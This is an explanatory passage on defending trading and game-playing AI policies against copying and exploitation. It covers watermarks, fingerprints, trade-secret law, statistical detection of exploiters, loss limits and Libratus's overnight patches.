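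Outsiders can search a dark pool by sending small orders. If a rival's offer to sell 100 shares trades immediately, somebody is probably buying. The fund can make this more expensive by setting a minimum trade size. If the fund's remaining purchases will raise the price by 2 cents, a rival loses $2 by selling 100 shares to detect the order, but $100 if the minimum forces it to sell 5,000. But a minimum also turns away genuine small sellers. The average order in van Kervel and Menkveld's Swedish data consisted of 156 trades worth about $14,000 each, so a high minimum would rule out many of the trades that normally fill such orders.

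Some exchanges delay incoming orders slightly. The US exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a fast trader can exploit a price change elsewhere. The delay does little to hide a large order, because fast traders like those van Kervel and Menkveld studied take hours to react to one, and a third of a millisecond makes no difference to them.

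The effect of a delay also depends on which orders are exempt. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted certain orders that could only wait in the book. Market makers could then withdraw their offers while a buyer's order was still on its way. The closest evidence on slowing down fast traders comes from Canada's charge on messages. Korajczyk and Murphy found that the charge made large trades cheaper and small ones more expensive.

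### How much protection secrecy provides

Secrecy forces a rival to spend more time and resources copying a policy. That can be enough if a strategy is profitable for only a few months, or if the owner replaces the policy before anyone can finish copying it. Secrecy also takes much less computation than retraining a Go program against thousands of processor-days of attacks.

A rival may not need access to a secret policy to exploit it, as the ring exploit's success against the unpublished Go program FineArt showed. An owner who has trained a private policy with the same methods as a public one should assume that it shares some of the public policy's weaknesses. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find and report those weaknesses before somebody exploits them.

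### Watermarks and fingerprints

The owner of a policy can add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the policy's behaviour, to help prove later that a rival copied it. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used a sequence of situations so unlikely that only a policy trained to follow it would complete it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, instead made the policy choose its actions with prearranged probabilities in certain states. Their watermark survived further training and compression of the network.

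A fingerprint relies on quirks that the policy already has. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) searches for small patterns that change a policy's action when added to its input, but do not affect independently trained policies in the same way. To test a suspect policy, a judge adds one of these patterns for 40 consecutive steps and counts how often the suspect takes the same action as the original. If the actions match at least 50% of the time, the pattern counts as a vote that the suspect is a copy. The judge tests ten patterns in this way and goes with the majority.

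Tekgul and Asokan tested the method on six policies for the video games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man. It identified every unmodified copy and flagged none of the 30 independent policies. In Pong, a stolen policy that the thief trained for another 200 episodes still received at least nine of ten votes. But adversarial training reduced the votes to zero with no loss of performance. The owner could counter this by adversarially training the policy before taking its fingerprints, in which case the stolen copy still received eight or nine of the ten votes after the same attack.

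These tests assumed that the thief had stolen the network itself. Copies made by imitation are harder to identify. Chen and colleagues' extracted copies, for example, failed to reproduce planted responses. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) measured how well a test could detect a marked robot policy, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. After behavioural cloning, one kind of mark scored 0.504 and 0.508. A mark that consistently biased the robot's actions scored between 0.74 and 0.87, presumably because a copy can learn a consistent bias.

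*Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) proposes hiding a watermark in a policy's choices between equally good actions. Suppose a secret key determines which of two such actions the policy takes in 200 situations. An independent policy would match the key about 100 times, with a standard error of 7. A suspect that matched it 150 times would almost certainly be a copy. The watermark would not reduce the policy's performance if the actions really were equally good.

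*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) describes a watermark for an owner who can only watch a suspect robot from outside. The paper acknowledges that training a copy on the policy's outputs may remove the mark, but notes that rate limits and usage fees make this expensive. Query limits and watermarks can therefore reinforce each other.

All these methods can deter someone from selling or openly using a copy, but they don't stop a rival from practising against a copy in private and then attacking the original. The owner would never see the copy, and the rival's attacking policy would not carry the mark because it doesn't behave like the original. FLARE also requires the judge to alter the suspect's inputs, which a private trading firm would be unlikely to allow without a court order.

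### What trade-secret law requires

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. For a trading policy, reasonable measures might include restricting access to the code, logging downloads and having employees sign confidentiality agreements. A defendant may still dispute that the strategy was ever secret, as happened in Jane Street's case against Millennium.

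An owner who sues must show that somebody acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly, for example by stealing code or breaking a duty of confidentiality. Under the Act, reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper. The European Union's 2016 directive on trade secrets also allows people to study or test a product that is publicly available, or one that they lawfully possess and have no valid duty not to examine.

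Trade-secret law is therefore most useful against former employees, hackers and business partners. It provides no general remedy against a rival who learns a policy by watching public trades, or whose own program has learned something similar. A service's terms can forbid customers to use their queries to copy its policy, but the owner still has to detect the copying.

### Telling exploitation from bad luck

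An owner can look for exploitation by comparing the policy's results against each opponent with the results it would expect. Small losses take a long time to distinguish from bad luck. If results have a standard deviation of σ per round and the policy loses an average of d per round more than it should, the loss reaches twice its standard error after

n = (2σ/d)²

rounds. Brown and Sandholm (2017) provide figures for estimating σ in no-limit poker. Their program Libratus beat four professionals by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands, with a p-value of 0.0002. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 14 big blinds per hand, if each hand is independent. The table shows how many hands an owner would need at that level of luck.

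| Average loss, big blinds per hand | Hands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 784 |
| 0.15 | about 35,000 |
| 0.05 | about 314,000 |
| 0.01 | about 7.8 million |

Even after this many hands, the owner has only a 50% chance of noticing, because half the time luck makes the observed loss smaller than the true one. Playing twice as many hands raises the chance to about 80%. An owner who monitors 100 opponents should also expect about two of them to look like exploiters through luck alone.

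Even a large loss can leave it unclear whether the winner was better. Carnegie Mellon University reported that four professionals finished a combined $732,713 ahead of its program Claudico in an 80,000-hand match in 2015. That is about $9 per hand, or 0.09 big blinds. The university said the lead was not quite statistically significant, so the match could not establish that the professionals were better than Claudico, though they may well have been.

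#### Looking for unusual situations

An owner can often detect probing much sooner by counting opponents' actions than by measuring losses. Suppose opponents normally use a certain bet size in 1% of hands, and one opponent uses it in 20 of 400. The owner would expect about 4, with a standard error of 2, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The same 400 hands would not be enough to confirm even a loss of one big blind per hand.

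A policy's owner could also use Li and Huang's test for finding an opponent's habits, because it allows for repeated checking, whereas an ordinary significance test run after every hand would eventually give a false alarm. Similarly, a Go program's owner could count how often each opponent builds a ring, which would give more warning than KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning.

Unusual behaviour can help the owner choose which games to examine, but it doesn't prove exploitation, since beginners also make strange moves. If the owner finds that the policy handles a situation in those games badly, they can repair the policy before proving that the opponent has profited.

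In many markets, a trading firm can't see who is on the other side of its trades. It can still look for patterns over time, such as several tiny purchases followed by a large sale, which would have revealed the method used against Timber Hill's robot. A market maker can also check prices shortly after each trade. If the shares it buys repeatedly drop in price within a minute, somebody may be exploiting its quotes, or may just have better information about the shares.

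#### Loss limits

A loss limit stops a policy automatically, before the owner has worked out what is wrong. Suppose a poker program stops after losing 280 big blinds. If the standard deviation is 14 big blinds per hand, luck alone would trigger the limit in about 5% of 100-hand sessions against an equally good opponent. An opponent who wins one big blind per hand would take 280 hands on average to reach the limit, and one who wins 0.05 would take 5,600. In a short session, the owner could rarely use the limit to tell either of them from a lucky opponent.

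Loss limits are more useful against attacks that take a lot of money at once. A cap on the total amount covered by open spending permissions would have limited JaredFromSubway's loss, even if the bot's owner had noticed nothing unusual in the earlier trades.

### Libratus's overnight repairs

Libratus played its match against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou over 20 days in January 2017. Each professional was guaranteed $20,000, and they shared another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst performer among them, so they had good reason to look for weaknesses in Libratus.

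In the first two of poker's four betting rounds, Libratus usually relied on a strategy it had prepared in advance for a limited set of bet sizes. If an opponent bet some other amount, it rounded the bet to a nearby size and replied to that. Rounding $101 to $100 does little harm, but the right reply to a bet of $150 may be different from the right reply to $100 or $200. In the last two rounds, Libratus calculated a new strategy in response to the exact size of each bet. In a small test game, a program that rounded an unfamiliar bet size had an exploitability of 1.465 big blinds per hand. Calculating a new reply reduced this to 0.119.

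The professionals could look for sizes that Libratus handled badly, so Brown and Sandholm had it fill these gaps overnight:

1. It counted how often the four professionals, taken together, had used each bet size in the first betting round that day.
2. It chose three sizes to repair, favouring those that were common and far from any size it had prepared for.
3. It calculated a near-equilibrium reply to each of them on a supercomputer.
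4. In the morning, it added the replies whose calculations had settled down sufficiently. Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus*, explain that it then used each new reply for similar bets too.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* quotes Tuomas Sandholm as saying that this patched the top three holes the professionals had "identified and exploited". Counting the bets was enough to show where the professionals were probing and where Libratus was relying most heavily on rounding. The procedure did not measure how much money each bet size was costing Libratus, which would seldom have been possible with about 6,000 hands a day.

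The repairs also did not depend on a model of the four professionals. Sandholm, in *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, contrasts this with programs that learn to exploit an opponent and become exploitable themselves. The repairs were meant to move Libratus closer to equilibrium, so they should have helped against other opponents as well. A partial exception was that some replies assumed the opponent would use only the new bet size, and Libratus played these only if the opponent used that size most of the time.

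Libratus also made its bets harder to study. When it began calculating a new strategy during a hand, it raised or lowered all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8%, so the professionals had to keep adapting to slightly different bets.

Libratus won by a wide margin and beat each professional individually. The match does not show how much the repairs contributed, because the professionals never played a version without them. Brown and Sandholm's separate tests against another poker program measured the benefit of calculating new strategies during play, but not of changing the prepared strategy overnight.

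### How a patch can fail

A patch can fix the situation the owner has noticed and leave similar ones unrepaired. Libratus could add only three bet sizes a night, so the professionals could try others the next day. If they had known how it chose which sizes to add, they might have used up its repairs by repeatedly making harmless bets of unusual sizes. In Go, blocking the passing exploit left KataGo open to the ring exploit, and training it on known ring exploits left it open to new ones.

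A patch can also create a new weakness. In poker, the best play in one part of the game depends on what the player would do elsewhere, because that determines what the opponent can infer from a bet. Brown and Sandholm showed this in a two-round game where the original strategy had an exploitability of 0.041 big blinds per hand. When they recalculated the final round by an unsafe method, which assumes the opponent has played as expected, exploitability rose to 0.397. A safe method reduced it to 0.010. The unsafe method worked well in two other games, so an owner who tested it only there could have missed the problem.

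An owner should therefore test the whole repaired policy, including against attacks it used to withstand. In a large game, training new attackers for this may take much longer than making the repair.

Owners of trading algorithms may also have to wait because EU rules require firms to retest an algorithm after any material change. If a rival is exploiting the algorithm in the meantime, the owner can immediately switch it off, reduce the size of its trades or return to an older version without the flaw, though each option gives up some profit.
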